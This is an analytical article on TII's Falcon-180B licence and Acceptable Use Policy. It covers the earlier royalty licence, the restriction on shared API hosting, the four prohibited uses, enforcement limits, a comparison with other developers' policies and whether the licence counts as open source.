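# The Falcon-180B License and Acceptable Use Policy of the Technology Innovation Institute

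## From a royalty licence to the Falcon-180B licence, May to September 2023

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a state research body in Abu Dhabi, released the language model Falcon-180B on 6 September 2023 under the Falcon-180B licence. Anyone who accepts the licence may download, run and alter the model, and sell products built on it, without paying TII. They need TII's agreement to offer the model to outsiders as a shared hosted service, and they must follow a separate Acceptable Use Policy (AUP), a short list of prohibited uses. In May 2023, TII had released a smaller model, Falcon-40B, under a licence that charged successful businesses a royalty, but by the end of that month it had dropped the royalty and moved Falcon-40B to a standard open-source licence.

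### TII, weights and licences

TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which is part of the Abu Dhabi government according to *Falcon*, an entry in the OSAI Index of how open AI models are. TII announced its first Falcon model, with 40 billion parameters, in March 2023. Its announcement, *Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute Introduces Falcon LLM* (2023), described the model as a "proprietary LLM" (large language model) and as an advance in the UAE's sovereign capabilities. TII published the weights two months later.

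Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines (inference) or train it further on new data (fine-tuning) without using the developer's servers. Once the weights are released, the developer has no technical means of supervising their use. Its remaining control rests on the licence, a written permission to copy and use the model, subject to conditions.

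Apache 2.0, one of the most common standard software licences, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute a work for any purpose, provided they keep certain notices. It also includes a licence to the contributors' relevant patents. Apache 2.0 meets the Open Source Definition, a set of ten criteria that the non-profit Open Source Initiative applies to licences. Two of these criteria, which matter for Falcon, are that a licence may not restrict who uses the software or what they use it for.

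### The royalty licence of May 2023

TII wrote its first public Falcon licence, the TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0, by altering Apache 2.0. It covered six models of between one and 40 billion parameters. TII (2023) warned in the licence's introductory note that the terms differed from other "open source" licences and that commercial users would owe royalties. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Technology Innovation Institute launches open source Falcon 40B AI model*, however, promoted the model as open source for research and commercial use, and contrasted it with most language models, whose developers allowed only non-commercial use.

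The licence defined Commercial Use as use that brings in revenue directly attributable to the model, or that can reasonably be expected to. A business with such a use had to apply to TII in writing, and needed permission however small its revenue. If TII agreed, it set a royalty rate in the written grant, and the rate was 10% unless the grant specified another. Each year, on the anniversary of the permission, the business had to report all revenue that it owed "directly or indirectly" to the model. It then had 30 days to pay the royalty on whatever exceeded $1 million. For annual attributable revenue *R* above that threshold, the default was:

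royalty = 10% × (*R* − $1,000,000)

A company with $3 million of attributable revenue would therefore have paid 10% of $2 million, or $200,000, which is about 6.7% of the total. A company with $900,000 would have paid nothing, but it still needed TII's permission and had to file the yearly account. The word "indirectly" could have made attributable revenue hard to determine. A consultancy that sold a Falcon-based tool and charged for training courses might have had to include the course fees.

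Users without a commercial permission paid nothing but had share-alike duties. If they distributed a modified Falcon, they had to do so under TII's licence, unmodified. Making the model available to third parties "via any means" counted as distribution, so offering a fine-tuned version through a public website would have been enough. They also had to supply the work in "Source" form, which TII defined to include the datasets used for training or fine-tuning. A university group that released a fine-tuned Falcon would therefore have had to release its fine-tuning data too. TII exempted the original Falcon models from this duty and distributed them only in "Object" form, which under the licence includes trained weights. Commercial users, by contrast, could set their own terms for their modifications.

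The licence expressly counted any machine learning model trained on Falcon's outputs as one of its "Derivative Works", the term for works based on Falcon. If a developer had Falcon-40B write dialogues and then trained an unrelated model on them, that second model would also have been subject to the licence, including its royalty and share-alike duties.

### Apache 2.0 for Falcon-40B

TII dropped these terms on 31 May 2023, announcing in *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) that Falcon-40B was royalty-free for commercial and research use under Apache 2.0. The same day, julien-c, a staff member at Hugging Face, the platform where TII publishes its models, replaced the model's licence tag to reflect the change (*license*, 2023).

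TII said it waived the royalty because of "global demand for inclusive access to AI". Ebtesam Almazrouei, who directed the TII unit behind the model, added that the waiver would promote inclusive technology "for a cohesive society". The announcement also listed practical benefits for adopters, including faster project starts and easier licence management. The last of these was the closest TII came to admitting that the first licence had been a burden. TII did not mention any complaints or say whether any company had applied for commercial permission.

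The switch to Apache 2.0 removed Falcon-40B's application procedure, royalty, share-alike duties and rule about outputs, but it did not commit TII to anything for later models. When a user on Hugging Face asked whether Falcon-180B ought to inherit the Apache licence, another user explained in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* why it need not. Apache 2.0 does not require later works to carry the same licence, and in any case TII, as the author of both models, needs no licence from itself. TII cannot, however, take back the permission it has already given for Falcon-40B. The commenter said they were not a lawyer, but the argument follows from how licences work, because a licence binds the people who receive it and leaves the owner free to set other terms for other works.

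### What the September licence grants

TII used that freedom for Falcon-180B. In its launch announcement, *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World’s Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023), TII called the model "open access", where it had called Falcon-40B open source, and described the new licence only as "based upon Apache 2.0". Users must accept both the licence and the AUP on the download page before downloading the weights. TII keeps the two texts as separate files in a public repository, *falcon-180b-license*.

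The Falcon-180B licence keeps much of the Apache framework. Section 2 gives each user a perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive and irrevocable copyright licence to copy the model, make derivative works, display and perform them in public, sublicense and distribute. Section 3 adds a patent licence on similar terms, limited to patents that a contributor's own contribution would necessarily infringe. A user who sues anyone for claimed patent infringement by the model loses the patent licence on the day of filing. Both licences are free of charge for everyone except a "Hosting User", a category that Section 9 creates, and both are subject to the remaining terms. "Irrevocable" therefore means that TII cannot withdraw the permission at will, but it does not protect a user who breaks the conditions.

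Section 4 sets the conditions for distributing the model. Four come from Apache 2.0: a distributor must provide a copy of the licence, mark the files it has changed, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and reproduce the contents of any NOTICE file. TII placed two new conditions before these. Anyone who distributes Falcon-180B or a derivative must include both the AUP's restrictions and the restrictions on hosting as enforceable terms in their own licence or contract. Someone who gets a fine-tuned version at third hand should therefore find these restrictions in the agreement that comes with it.

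Beyond those conditions, distributors have much more freedom than non-commercial users had in May. Clause 4.2 lets them add their own copyright statement and attach different terms to their modifications, or to a derivative work as a whole. A company may fine-tune Falcon-180B, keep its data private and sell the result under its own licence, as long as that licence includes the AUP and the hosting limits. Clause 4.2 appears in a copy of TII (2023) that a user uploaded to Hugging Face, but not in the Falcon-180B licence on the Falcon website's terms page (TII, 2024), which goes from clause 4.1 straight to Section 5. The same page includes the clause in TII's licence for Falcon 2, a later model, so the omission looks like a publishing error rather than a change of policy.

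Section 6 requires any public statement about a derivative work to credit TII by prominently stating that the work "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute". A user can ask TII for a reasonably adjusted wording, and TII may not unreasonably refuse or delay. The May licence required the same sentence, and also required users to follow TII's reasonable requests about its phrasing and prominence. TII dropped that second requirement in September.

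Under the May licence, a business that earned revenue from Falcon needed permission and might owe a royalty. In September TII removed the general royalty and the need for permission for commercial use, and instead restricted one kind of business, hosting the model for others. It also added conduct rules, which the May licence lacked, by binding users to the AUP. Finally, it deleted the words that had made models trained on Falcon's outputs Derivative Works. A developer who trains a separate model on text from Falcon-180B therefore no longer has to apply TII's licence to that model, although clause 5.2 forbids using the outputs to create works for a purpose that conflicts with the AUP.

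### Section 9: who may host the model

The hosting limit matters more for Falcon-180B than it would for a small model. TII wrote in *falcon-180B*, the model's documentation page on Hugging Face, that running it swiftly takes at least 400 gigabytes of memory, and that running it at full precision takes about eight of Nvidia's A100 data-centre processors. Few individuals or small firms own such equipment. They usually rely on an API instead, which lets a customer's program send text to a model on someone else's servers and get the output back. One provider can then spread the cost of the machines over many customers, but Section 9 restricts this arrangement.

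Clause 9.1 defines Hosting Use as using Falcon-180B or a derivative, including fine-tuned versions, to offer third parties "shared instances or managed services" in the form of an API for inference or fine-tuning. A shared instance is a single running copy of the model that serves several customers, and a managed service is one that the provider operates on the customer's behalf.

Clause 9.2 then makes an exception for applications and integrated end-user products that use the model in the background. The test is roughly whether the customer is buying a product built on the model or access to the model itself. A tool for summarising contracts would fall under the exception, but a service that lets customers send any text to Falcon-180B and receive its raw output would not.

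Under clause 9.3, the licence does not grant permission for Hosting Use. A would-be host must apply to TII by email and provide whatever information TII requires. If TII agrees, the applicant becomes a Hosting User under clause 9.4, and a separate licence from TII governs its use. The public text contains no price, approval criteria or deadline for a reply, whereas the May licence stated a default rate and a threshold.

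TII answered questions about these rules in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The table lists the main cases, with the part of the licence that best explains each answer.

| Case | TII's answer | Basis in the licence |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs the model inside an internal tool, on its own or leased servers | Allowed | No third-party users, so clause 9.1 does not apply |
| A developer sells an app built on the model | Allowed | Clause 9.2, the exception for applications |
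| A provider rents out servers on which a customer runs its own dedicated copy | Allowed | The provider supplies computing power and the customer supplies the model |
| A provider sells access to a shared copy through an API | Needs a separate licence | Clauses 9.1 and 9.3 |

The FAQ describes the restriction more narrowly than the licence does. It says that only shared instances are restricted, while clause 9.1 also mentions managed services. Suppose a cloud company sets up a private copy of Falcon-180B for one client, maintains it and gives the client an API. Under clause 9.1 this could be a managed service, and so Hosting Use, but under the FAQ it is a dedicated instance, and so free. TII's summary on the front page of its Falcon website, now under the heading *Introducing Falcon‑Emirati, Falcon‑ASR & Falcon‑OCR-Arabic*, supports the FAQ's reading, because it refers to "shared instances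 of the model or its derivatives as a managed service", as if the two were the same. But the FAQ also told readers to refer to the full licence, so a cautious provider would have asked TII first.

TII's FAQ also differs from the licence on payment. It described the ban as one on "monetizing" direct access to shared instances, but clause 9.1 covers free services as well as paid ones. This mattered immediately to Petals, a non-commercial research project whose software runs large models across many people's computers. Its developers added support for Falcon-180B on the day of the release, but only in their chatbot app. They wrote that it was not clear whether they could also provide a Python interface for inference and fine-tuning, and that they were waiting for TII to clarify. This distinction closely follows Section 9, because a chatbot is an end-user product, while a programming interface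 to a shared model is very nearly what clause 9.1 describes.

One of the developers, justheuristic, asked for permission in a Hugging Face thread titled *The email from the license seems unreachable*. The post explained the project, asked whether it could use the model, and reported that messages to the address in the licence were bouncing from all major email services. The thread contains no reply from TII. This is a single report, and the fault may have been brief, but the licence offered no other way to get permission.

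### A wrong section number

Clause 4.1(b), which requires distributors to pass on the hosting limits, cites the wrong section. It refers to the restrictions "as set out in Section 8", but Section 8 of the Falcon-180B licence covers trademarks, and the hosting rules are in Section 9. The error appears in both the user's copy on Hugging Face and the version on TII's website.

The wrong section number in clause 4.1(b) is probably left over from a draft that TII made before it inserted a new Section 5 on acceptable use. In the May licence, Section 7 covered trademarks and Section 8 covered commercial use. The insertion moved every later section down by one, so trademarks became Section 8 and hosting, which replaced commercial use, became Section 9. TII has not explained the discrepancy, and this account is inferred from the numbering. The practical harm is likely small, because the clause refers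 to "hosting-based restrictions", which only one section contains, and clauses 2.2 and 3.2 correctly refer to Section 9.

### Why TII limited hosting

TII gave no reason for the limit in the licence, the FAQ or the summary on its website, and did not mention the limit in the launch announcement. In *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, the user wrh00 asked what had motivated the modified licence. Other users responded, but nobody from TII did.

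The following month, Alek Tarkowski proposed an explanation in *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), an opinion piece for the digital policy think tank Open Future. He observed that Falcon's documentation did not explain the added limits. He also noted that TII had trained the model on Amazon's cloud service, which was already offering it to customers, apparently without being bound by the hosting rule. Tarkowski concluded that one could see the rule as protecting TII's relationship with Amazon against rival cloud companies. TII itself documented that it trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 processors at Amazon, but the commercial arrangement is conjecture, and Tarkowski acknowledged that there was no public information about the partnership. Section 9 has no exemption for Amazon, but Amazon would not need one, because clause 9.4 allows TII to sign a private licence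 with any host, on terms outsiders would not see.

TII may simply have wanted to charge cloud companies, the customers most likely to earn large sums from a model of this size. That motive would fit the text equally well. TII had given up its royalty on Falcon-40B in May, and clauses 2.2 and 3.2 of the new licence promise free use to everyone except Hosting Users, which left TII able to charge them. There is no public record of whether it ever did.

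## The Acceptable Use Policy and its four prohibitions

The hosting limit concerns the few companies that might offer Falcon-180B through an API. The AUP applies to every user, including someone who runs the model privately and earns nothing from it. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) consists of one sentence with four numbered items. The user agrees not to use the model, or any work derived from it:

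1. in a way that breaks any applicable law or regulation, whether local, national or international;
2. to exploit or harm "minors and/or living beings" in any way, or to attempt to do so;
3. to generate or spread "verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others";
4. to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

The four prohibitions are almost identical in wording to four of the eleven restrictions in *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence under which Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser and other contributors released the image generator Stable Diffusion. RAIL stands for Responsible AI License, a family of licences that grant broad permission but ban listed uses. TII's main change was to add "living beings" to a restriction that originally protected only minors. TII's ban on harmful falsehoods also omits "and/or content" after "information". BigScience, the research collaboration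 behind the language model BLOOM, explained that it introduced such wording when it adapted its BLOOM licence for other kinds of model, so TII may have worked from the older BLOOM text.

TII left out the other seven restrictions, which cover harmful uses of personal information, automated decisions that affect people's legal rights, two kinds of discrimination, the manipulation of vulnerable groups, medical advice, and uses in law enforcement, immigration and the courts. TII does not explain the selection in the AUP. A police force that used Falcon-180B to predict who would commit fraud would breach the Stable Diffusion licence's list, but it would breach TII's only if the practice was illegal or fell under one of the other three prohibitions.

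### What the prohibitions cover

Neither the AUP nor the licence defines the terms used in the prohibitions. The ban on lawbreaking refers to "applicable" law, and the licence has no clause choosing a country's law, so what the ban prohibits will often depend on where the user acts. It covers fraud, malware and child abuse imagery wherever these are crimes, although it doesn't name them. It also covers breaches of local speech laws, so text that is acceptable in one country may breach the AUP in another.

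"Living beings" is the broadest phrase in the policy. It includes adults and, read literally, animals and plants. A firm that used Falcon-180B to plan pest control would be trying to harm living beings, and one that used it to run a fish farm would arguably be exploiting them. TII probably did not mean to ban either use, but the text makes no exception. The phrase may also cover designing weapons for use against people, which the AUP does not mention by name.

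The ban on falsehoods is much narrower, because it applies only when the information is verifiably false and the user intends harm. Suppose someone believes a false rumour that a bridge has closed, has Falcon-180B write it up as a news story, and posts it. The story may cause trouble, but the user has not breached this prohibition because they did not intend harm. Even a deliberate hoax, written for amusement, would fall outside it.

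The harassment ban is harder to interpret because of the word "disparage". Defamation generally requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation, but a person can disparage someone by saying something true. Read literally, the AUP therefore bans an honest but harsh product review, if "others" includes companies. It also bans a satirical attack on a politician, since the satire is meant to belittle its target. But the words "or otherwise harass" suggest a narrower reading, in which disparagement counts only when it amounts to harassment. The review and the satire would then be acceptable unless they were part of a campaign of abuse. The narrower reading seems more sensible, but a publisher could not be sure that TII shared it. In a country where insulting officials is a crime, the satire could also breach the AUP's ban on lawbreaking.

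### How the licence makes the policy binding

Clause 5.1 of the Falcon-180B licence requires users to comply with the AUP "at all times" and to ensure that anyone using the model for them or on their behalf does so too. A company is therefore responsible for its employees' and contractors' compliance, but probably not for that of customers who use the model for their own purposes.

Clause 5.2 extends the AUP to works that users make, "directly or indirectly", from the model's outputs. If a campaigner uses Falcon-180B to write a script containing lies about a rival's health, turning that script into a video breaches the clause, even if the campaigner makes the video with other software.

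Clause 4.1(a) requires anyone who distributes the weights to pass on the AUP's restrictions. It is less clear whether this duty applies to a company that keeps the weights and offers only a chatbot, because its customers receive text rather than a copy of the model, and the licence does not define distribution. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* avoids this ambiguity by counting hosted access as distribution and requiring licensees to make all their users comply.

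Mitchell (2023), a lawyer, argued in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* that the nearly identical clause in the RAIL licences obliges distributors to make the restrictions enforceable, but does not clearly oblige them to enforce anything. The clause also leaves open who may sue. If a company modifies a model and one of its customers uses the new version to harass someone, Mitchell could not tell whether the victim or the original developer would have a claim. TII's clause has the same weakness, but TII's position is somewhat better because distributors must also give each recipient a copy of TII's licence, under which TII grants permission directly to whoever uses the model.

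### TII's power to change the policy

The licence defines the AUP as the latest version on TII's Falcon website, and clause 5.3 tells users to monitor that address for updates. Users on Hugging Face objected to this in 2023. In a discussion of the licence started by wrh00, one commenter asked how this differed from letting TII revoke the licence at any time without warning, and speculated that TII might bring back its royalty once people were comfortable with the model. A commenter in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* argued that if TII wanted a successful company's money, it could "add one line into their AUP" and put the company out of business. The commenter thought this was worse than the royalty licence of May 2023.

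The text largely supports the objection. TII's "irrevocable" permission is "subject to" the licence's other terms, which include compliance with whatever AUP is current. No clause requires TII to notify users of a change, give them time to adapt or obtain their consent, and nothing expressly limits what TII may add. A distributor who copied the four prohibitions into a customer contract would also have to update that contract after a change.

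A new royalty would be harder to justify, because in clauses 2.2 and 3.2 TII promises free use to everyone except approved hosts. TII could try to get around this by banning commercial use in the AUP and selling exemptions. A business could object that such a ban has nothing to do with acceptable use and defeats the promise of a free licence, and the licence does not settle that dispute.

The licence also has no clause that ends a user's permission after a breach of the AUP. Its only termination clause concerns patent lawsuits and ends only the patent licence. The effect of a breach would therefore depend on how a court read "subject to". If compliance is a condition of the permission, a user who breaks the AUP is using the model without a licence and may infringe TII's copyright. If it is only a promise, the permission continues and TII can at most claim for breach of contract. Either way,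 the users were right that "irrevocable" gives a business little protection against a new rule.

TII does not appear to have used this power. It added the AUP to its licence repository at release, and the file was still the original 11 months later. A copy of TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) that a user had saved on Hugging Face by mid-2024 has the same four prohibitions as the version on TII's website in 2026. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), which covers later models, repeats them. These copies cannot rule out a brief change that TII later reversed.

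### Comparison with other developers in April 2024

TII's policy prohibited the fewest uses of the 30 that Klyman (2024) compared in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. For each developer, Klyman looked for binding use restrictions first in the terms of service, then in the licence of its main model, and finally in any document they referred to. Klyman read each policy line by line, listed every distinct prohibited use, and then checked all the policies against the combined list. This produced 127 categories, and Klyman marked each one 1 for a developer that explicitly named it and 0 otherwise.

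| Developer | Categories named | Weights of main model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69 | Closed |
| Cohere | 46 | Closed |
| OpenAI | 46 | Closed |
| Meta | 44 | Open |
| Stability AI | 44 | Open |
| Mistral | 38 | Open |
| Together | 7 | Open |
| TII | 6 | Open |

TII's four items count as six categories because a single item can cover more than one use. They include misinformation, harassment and harm to children, which are three of the five most common subjects. TII omits the other two, privacy and discrimination, which each appear in 21 policies. It also omits medical advice, which appears in eight policies, and weapons and surveillance, which appear in seven each. Google, for example, banned tracking people without their consent. TII was also one of eight developers with no explicit ban on using a model's outputs to train other models.

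The count measures how much a policy spells out, not how much it forbids. Klyman marked a category only where the wording was nearly identical, so TII's rule against harming "living beings" would not count as a ban on weapons. All 30 policies prohibited illegal content, and more than 40 of the 127 categories concerned content that may be illegal. TII's ban on lawbreaking therefore covers many uses that Anthropic listed one by one. The difference between a general ban and a specific list matters most for conduct that is harmful but legal, such as surveillance in a country that permits it. In an earlier post on this research, Klyman described TII's policy as "fairly minimal" and its rule on false information as more lenient than some other developers' complete bans.

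Klyman also measured how often each pair of developers agreed across the 127 categories, and found TII's policy very similar to those of Together and Reka. The similarity comes mostly from categories that all three left out, because the measure counts a shared omission as agreement. TII named six categories and Together seven, so even if they had no prohibition in common, they would differ on only 13 categories and agree on the other 114, or about 90%.

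These figures describe the policies as of April 2024. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) cites versions that Anthropic updated in June 2024, Google in December 2024 and OpenAI in January 2025, so the counts for those companies may be out of date. TII's count should still be six, since its text is the same.

### Enforcement after download

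A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse and close accounts. OpenAI closed the account of a developer who had used its model to imitate the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. TII cannot monitor or shut off a copy of Falcon-180B on someone else's machine, and would normally learn of a breach only if the results became public. Klyman considered strict enforcement "near impossible" for models that people run locally. The Stable Diffusion licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but TII's has no such clause.

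TII would also face legal obstacles if it identified an offender. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights may not qualify for copyright in the United States, because they can be seen as purely functional. Without copyright, TII could not treat a breach of the AUP as infringement. It might still have a contract with anyone who accepted the terms on its download page, but that contract would not bind anyone else. Researchers regularly upload copies of models under different licences, and someone who downloads such a copy may never have accepted TII's terms.

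Even a contract claim could fail in the United States, where federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would give a company copyright-like control over material that copyright does not protect. Henderson and Lemley think that rules on responsible use are more likely to survive than bans on competition, because they protect interests such as privacy and public safety. This helps TII, since all four of its prohibitions concern harmful conduct. But the analysis covers US law, and TII's licence does not specify which country's law applies.

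The case for such terms rests mainly on deterrence. Klyman expects companies to comply to avoid legal risk, and points out that most users have no interest in producing prohibited content. Mitchell argues that a credible legal threat can deter people who read the terms and know that someone could hold them to account. Falcon-180B's hardware requirements strengthen this argument somewhat, because they made organisations more likely than individuals to use the model. Legal threats would be much less likely to deter an anonymous harasser with access to suitable machines.

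Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to ban, partly because private terms can discourage legitimate research. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses reforms that would void problematic terms and penalise companies for accumulating unenforceable ones. Relying on legislation instead of TII's policy would make little difference to conduct that is already illegal, but it would remove the policy's extra limits on lawful conduct, including the vague ban on disparagement.

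There is no public record of TII enforcing the AUP against anyone, although a private warning would not be public. A lack of enforcement would not be unusual. Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms by 2025, even where there was clear evidence of misuse.

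## Whether the licence was open source: reactions from September 2023

Falcon-180B was not open source under the standard definition, because TII restricted both hosting and what people could use the model for. TII's launch release did not call it open source, but an Abu Dhabi government department, some journalists and, once, TII's own project leader did.

### What people called the model

In the launch release, TII reserved "open source" for Falcon-40B and called Falcon-180B "open access", a term that normally describes academic articles anyone may read free of charge. On the model's documentation page, TII called the licence "permissive", a word software developers usually apply to licences with very few conditions, such as Apache 2.0. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) uses the same word for the licences of all three main Falcon models.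 However, a table in the paper lists the two smaller models under Apache 2.0 and Falcon-180B under a "Responsible use license", a label that fits the AUP but does not indicate the hosting limit.

Others used the term "open source" less carefully. Arab News' *Abu Dhabi research center launches Falcon 180B model to boost generative AI* (2023) had "open source" in its summary and "open access" in the article itself. In *Deploy Falcon 180B on Amazon SageMaker*, a guide for developers, Schmid (2023) called Falcon-180B the biggest open source model. In November, the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2023) announced that the emirate's public services platform would try out the Falcon models, and described Falcon-180B as "open-source and royalty-free with weights".

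TII also contributed to the confusion. In an Amazon press release published by Zawya, Ebtesam Almazrouei, who led the project, called Falcon-180B an "open-access tool" and then cited the benefits of "open sourcing this technology". By contrast, *TII announces Falcon 180B LLM*, an item in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News from the week of the launch, concluded that the model was "simply not built to be an open source model".

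### The licence against the Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives the ten criteria with a short rationale for each. The Falcon-180B licence satisfies some of them. Anyone may sell or give away copies without paying a royalty (criterion 1), and may modify the model and distribute the result (criterion 3). The licence conflicts with four others. The assessments in the table come from comparing the two texts, not from a ruling by the Open Source Initiative.

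| Criterion | Hosting limit | AUP |
|---|---|---|
| 5. No discrimination against persons or groups | Arguable: it mainly affects cloud companies, but it restricts an activity rather than a group | No clear conflict: the same rules bind everyone |
| 6. No restriction on fields of endeavour | Fails: it bars a line of business | Fails: it bars certain purposes |
| 7. Recipients need no additional licence | Fails for hosting, which needs a separate licence from TII | No clear conflict |
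| 10. No provision that depends on a technology or style of interface | Probably fails: it applies only to services offered through an API | No conflict |

Criterion 6 is the clearest obstacle to calling the licence open source. The Open Source Initiative says this criterion is mainly meant to stop licences from excluding commercial users, and selling access to a model through an API is a commercial use. Whether the licence fails criterion 10 is less certain. Section 9 treats a chatbot and an API differently even when they run the same model for the same people, but the Open Source Initiative wrote criterion 10 mainly to prevent licences from requiring users to click "I agree".

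In the AUP, TII banned illegal use and so made every breach of the law a breach of the licence. According to the Open Source Initiative's note on export controls, a licence may remind users that they have to obey export laws, but it may not make those laws part of its own terms. By the same reasoning, TII could have reminded users to obey the law but not made this a term of the licence, even if the ban takes away nothing that users were entitled to do.

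Each restriction fails criterion 6 on its own, so TII would have had to remove both to make the licence open source. If it had dropped only the hosting limit, the licence would have been much like those in the RAIL family, which also restrict uses.

Criterion 2 raises a problem that new licence terms could not solve, because it requires developers to supply source code in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. TII defined "Source" in the licence in almost the same way and listed training datasets as an example, but it released Falcon-180B "in Object form only". By TII's own definitions, users did not receive the source. They did not receive it for Falcon-40B either, so people who call that model open source are referring to its licence, not to everything that went into making it.

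### Why Falcon-40B's licence did not carry over

The contrast with Falcon-40B led a Hugging Face user to ask whether TII was allowed to change licences. Apache 2.0 permits the change. Commenters in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* pointed out that even a copyleft licence, which requires others to release modified versions under the same terms, would not have bound TII, because it owned both models.

The user who raised the question had assumed that Falcon-180B was based on Falcon-40B, and the commenter who replied took no position on this. The two models have a similar design, but the training figures suggest that TII trained them separately. Almazrouei and colleagues report that TII trained Falcon-40B on 1,000 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and Falcon-180B on 3,500 billion, and that Falcon-180B took about 16 times as much computation. Falcon-180B therefore probably contains none of Falcon-40B's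 weights, in which case it would not be a derivative of that model even if someone other than TII had made it.

Middle East AI News reported that TII had "withdrawn the licence" for Falcon-40B. The report appears to be mistaken. On the day TII released Falcon-180B, the developers of Petals still described Falcon-40B as available under Apache 2.0, and Almazrouei and colleagues listed it under that licence in their paper.

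### Training data and the 2024 definition of open source AI

The Open Source Initiative wrote its original definition for software. It released a separate definition for AI on 28 October 2024, as reported in BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024). Under the AI definition, people must be able to use a system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission", and to study, modify and share it. The Falcon-180B licence also fails this test, for the same two reasons: hosts have to ask TII for permission, and the AUP rules out some purposes.

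The definition also requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "Data Information", which must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This information includes where all the training data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and where others can get whatever is available. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* adds, in its answers to common questions, that developers must share data they are free to pass on, but need only describe data they cannot share, such as medical records.

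TII published a fair amount about Falcon-180B's data, but probably not enough to meet this standard. According to TII's documentation page, 82% of the data came from RefinedWeb, TII's filtered collection of web pages, and the rest consisted of books, conversations, code and technical texts. The page lists Reddit, Stack Overflow and Hacker News as sources of conversations, but gives no sources for the books or code. Its token counts add up to 1,000 billion, although TII trained the model on 3,500 billion. Since 1,000 billion is the total for Falcon-40B, TII may have copied the figures from the smaller model's page.

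Almazrouei and colleagues explain the filtering and the custom training software at length. The TII releases they list are the models and a 600-billion-token extract of RefinedWeb, about 12% of the English dataset's 5,000 billion tokens. They do not list the training software.

The Open Source Initiative was more optimistic. It listed Falcon among the systems that "would probably pass" if their developers changed the licence or other legal terms, which implies that the released components were adequate. It did not specify which Falcon model it meant, though the need for a new licence fits Falcon-180B better than the Apache-licensed Falcon-40B. Volunteers had reviewed the systems to test a draft of the definition, and the organisation stressed that their results were not certifications. Its *Open Source AI Definition* update of 3 June 2024 also reported that reviewers had to look for legal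 documents on their own and left many entries blank, so the favourable remark is weak evidence about Falcon's data and code.

Some critics wanted a stricter test. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, objected that the definition requires too little information about training data to ensure that the public can reproduce a system. FOSS Force (2025) found that Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, and Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, still rejected the AI definition almost a year after its release. If full training data were required, Falcon-180B and Falcon-40B would both fail under any licence.

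### The openwashing charge

Alek Tarkowski, writing for Open Future in October 2023, asked whether Falcon-180B was "openwashing", the practice of presenting a restricted product as open. His main example was Llama 2, which Meta called open source even though its licence limited competitors. He thought TII's release followed a similar pattern, and quoted its statement that all its models were "open source or open access". He found the term "open access" confusing outside academic publishing, and worried that such releases would dilute the meaning of open source.

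The charge fits Almazrouei's remark and the government announcement better than it fits TII's launch release, which did distinguish between the two models. TII also warned at the top of the licence that its terms differed from those of other "open access" licences and that hosted services might need a separate licence. Still, people who read only the launch release would have learned that the licence was based on Apache 2.0, but not that TII had added restrictions the Open Source Definition does not allow.

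Tarkowski considered limits on behaviour, such as those in the AUP, a "vital licensing innovation" that addresses some of the risks of AI. He acknowledged that some supporters of open source find them unacceptable, while others see them as a way to balance sharing with risk management. He regarded the hosting limit as anti-competitive and more controversial than the limits on behaviour.

The licence's conditions on use are much easier to defend on safety grounds than its limit on hosting. A developer cannot supervise weights it has released, so it has a case for putting some conditions on their use, even if TII's own list is short and vague. But a company that runs a shared API can monitor its customers and cut off those who misuse the model. By restricting shared hosting, TII may have pushed some users towards private copies, which nobody monitors.

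Tarkowski's main concern was control over computing power. Few companies own enough hardware to run large models for many users, so most organisations have to rent it from cloud providers. He drew on researchers' argument that, under these conditions, releasing a model brings the cloud companies new customers without spreading power more widely. In his view, TII's decision to restrict hosting confirmed how important hosting was to the business. He favoured public investment in computing infrastructure so that public institutions would depend less on large companies.

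The hosting limit prevents cloud companies from selling shared access to TII's model without TII's agreement, so it could be seen as a check on them. But it applies equally to a university or public agency that wants to run a shared service. The limit moves some control from the cloud companies to TII, and does little for organisations that have no hardware of their own.

TII's defenders could reply that most businesses needed no permission and paid nothing. Tarkowski himself thought the hosting limit probably did not affect researchers and amateurs who ran the model on their own machines.

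These freedoms were real but expensive to use. *Falcon 180B foundation model from TII is now available via Amazon SageMaker*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, put the model's size at 335 gigabytes. Amazon's service supported the full version on only one type of server, available in two US regions. Customers could run a compressed version on another type, but it took about five times as long to produce each token. Without a shared API, a small firm with a few hundred questions a day would have had to rent a whole server.

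### Did the licence protect Amazon?

The documents suggest that AWS (Amazon Web Services) could offer Falcon-180B because its customers deployed the model on dedicated servers in an isolated network. TII expressly allowed hosting providers to lease computing power for dedicated copies. Under the FAQ's interpretation, AWS therefore needed no special treatment, and its competitors could have offered the same thing. This explanation is simpler than Tarkowski's inference that the hosting limit protected Amazon.

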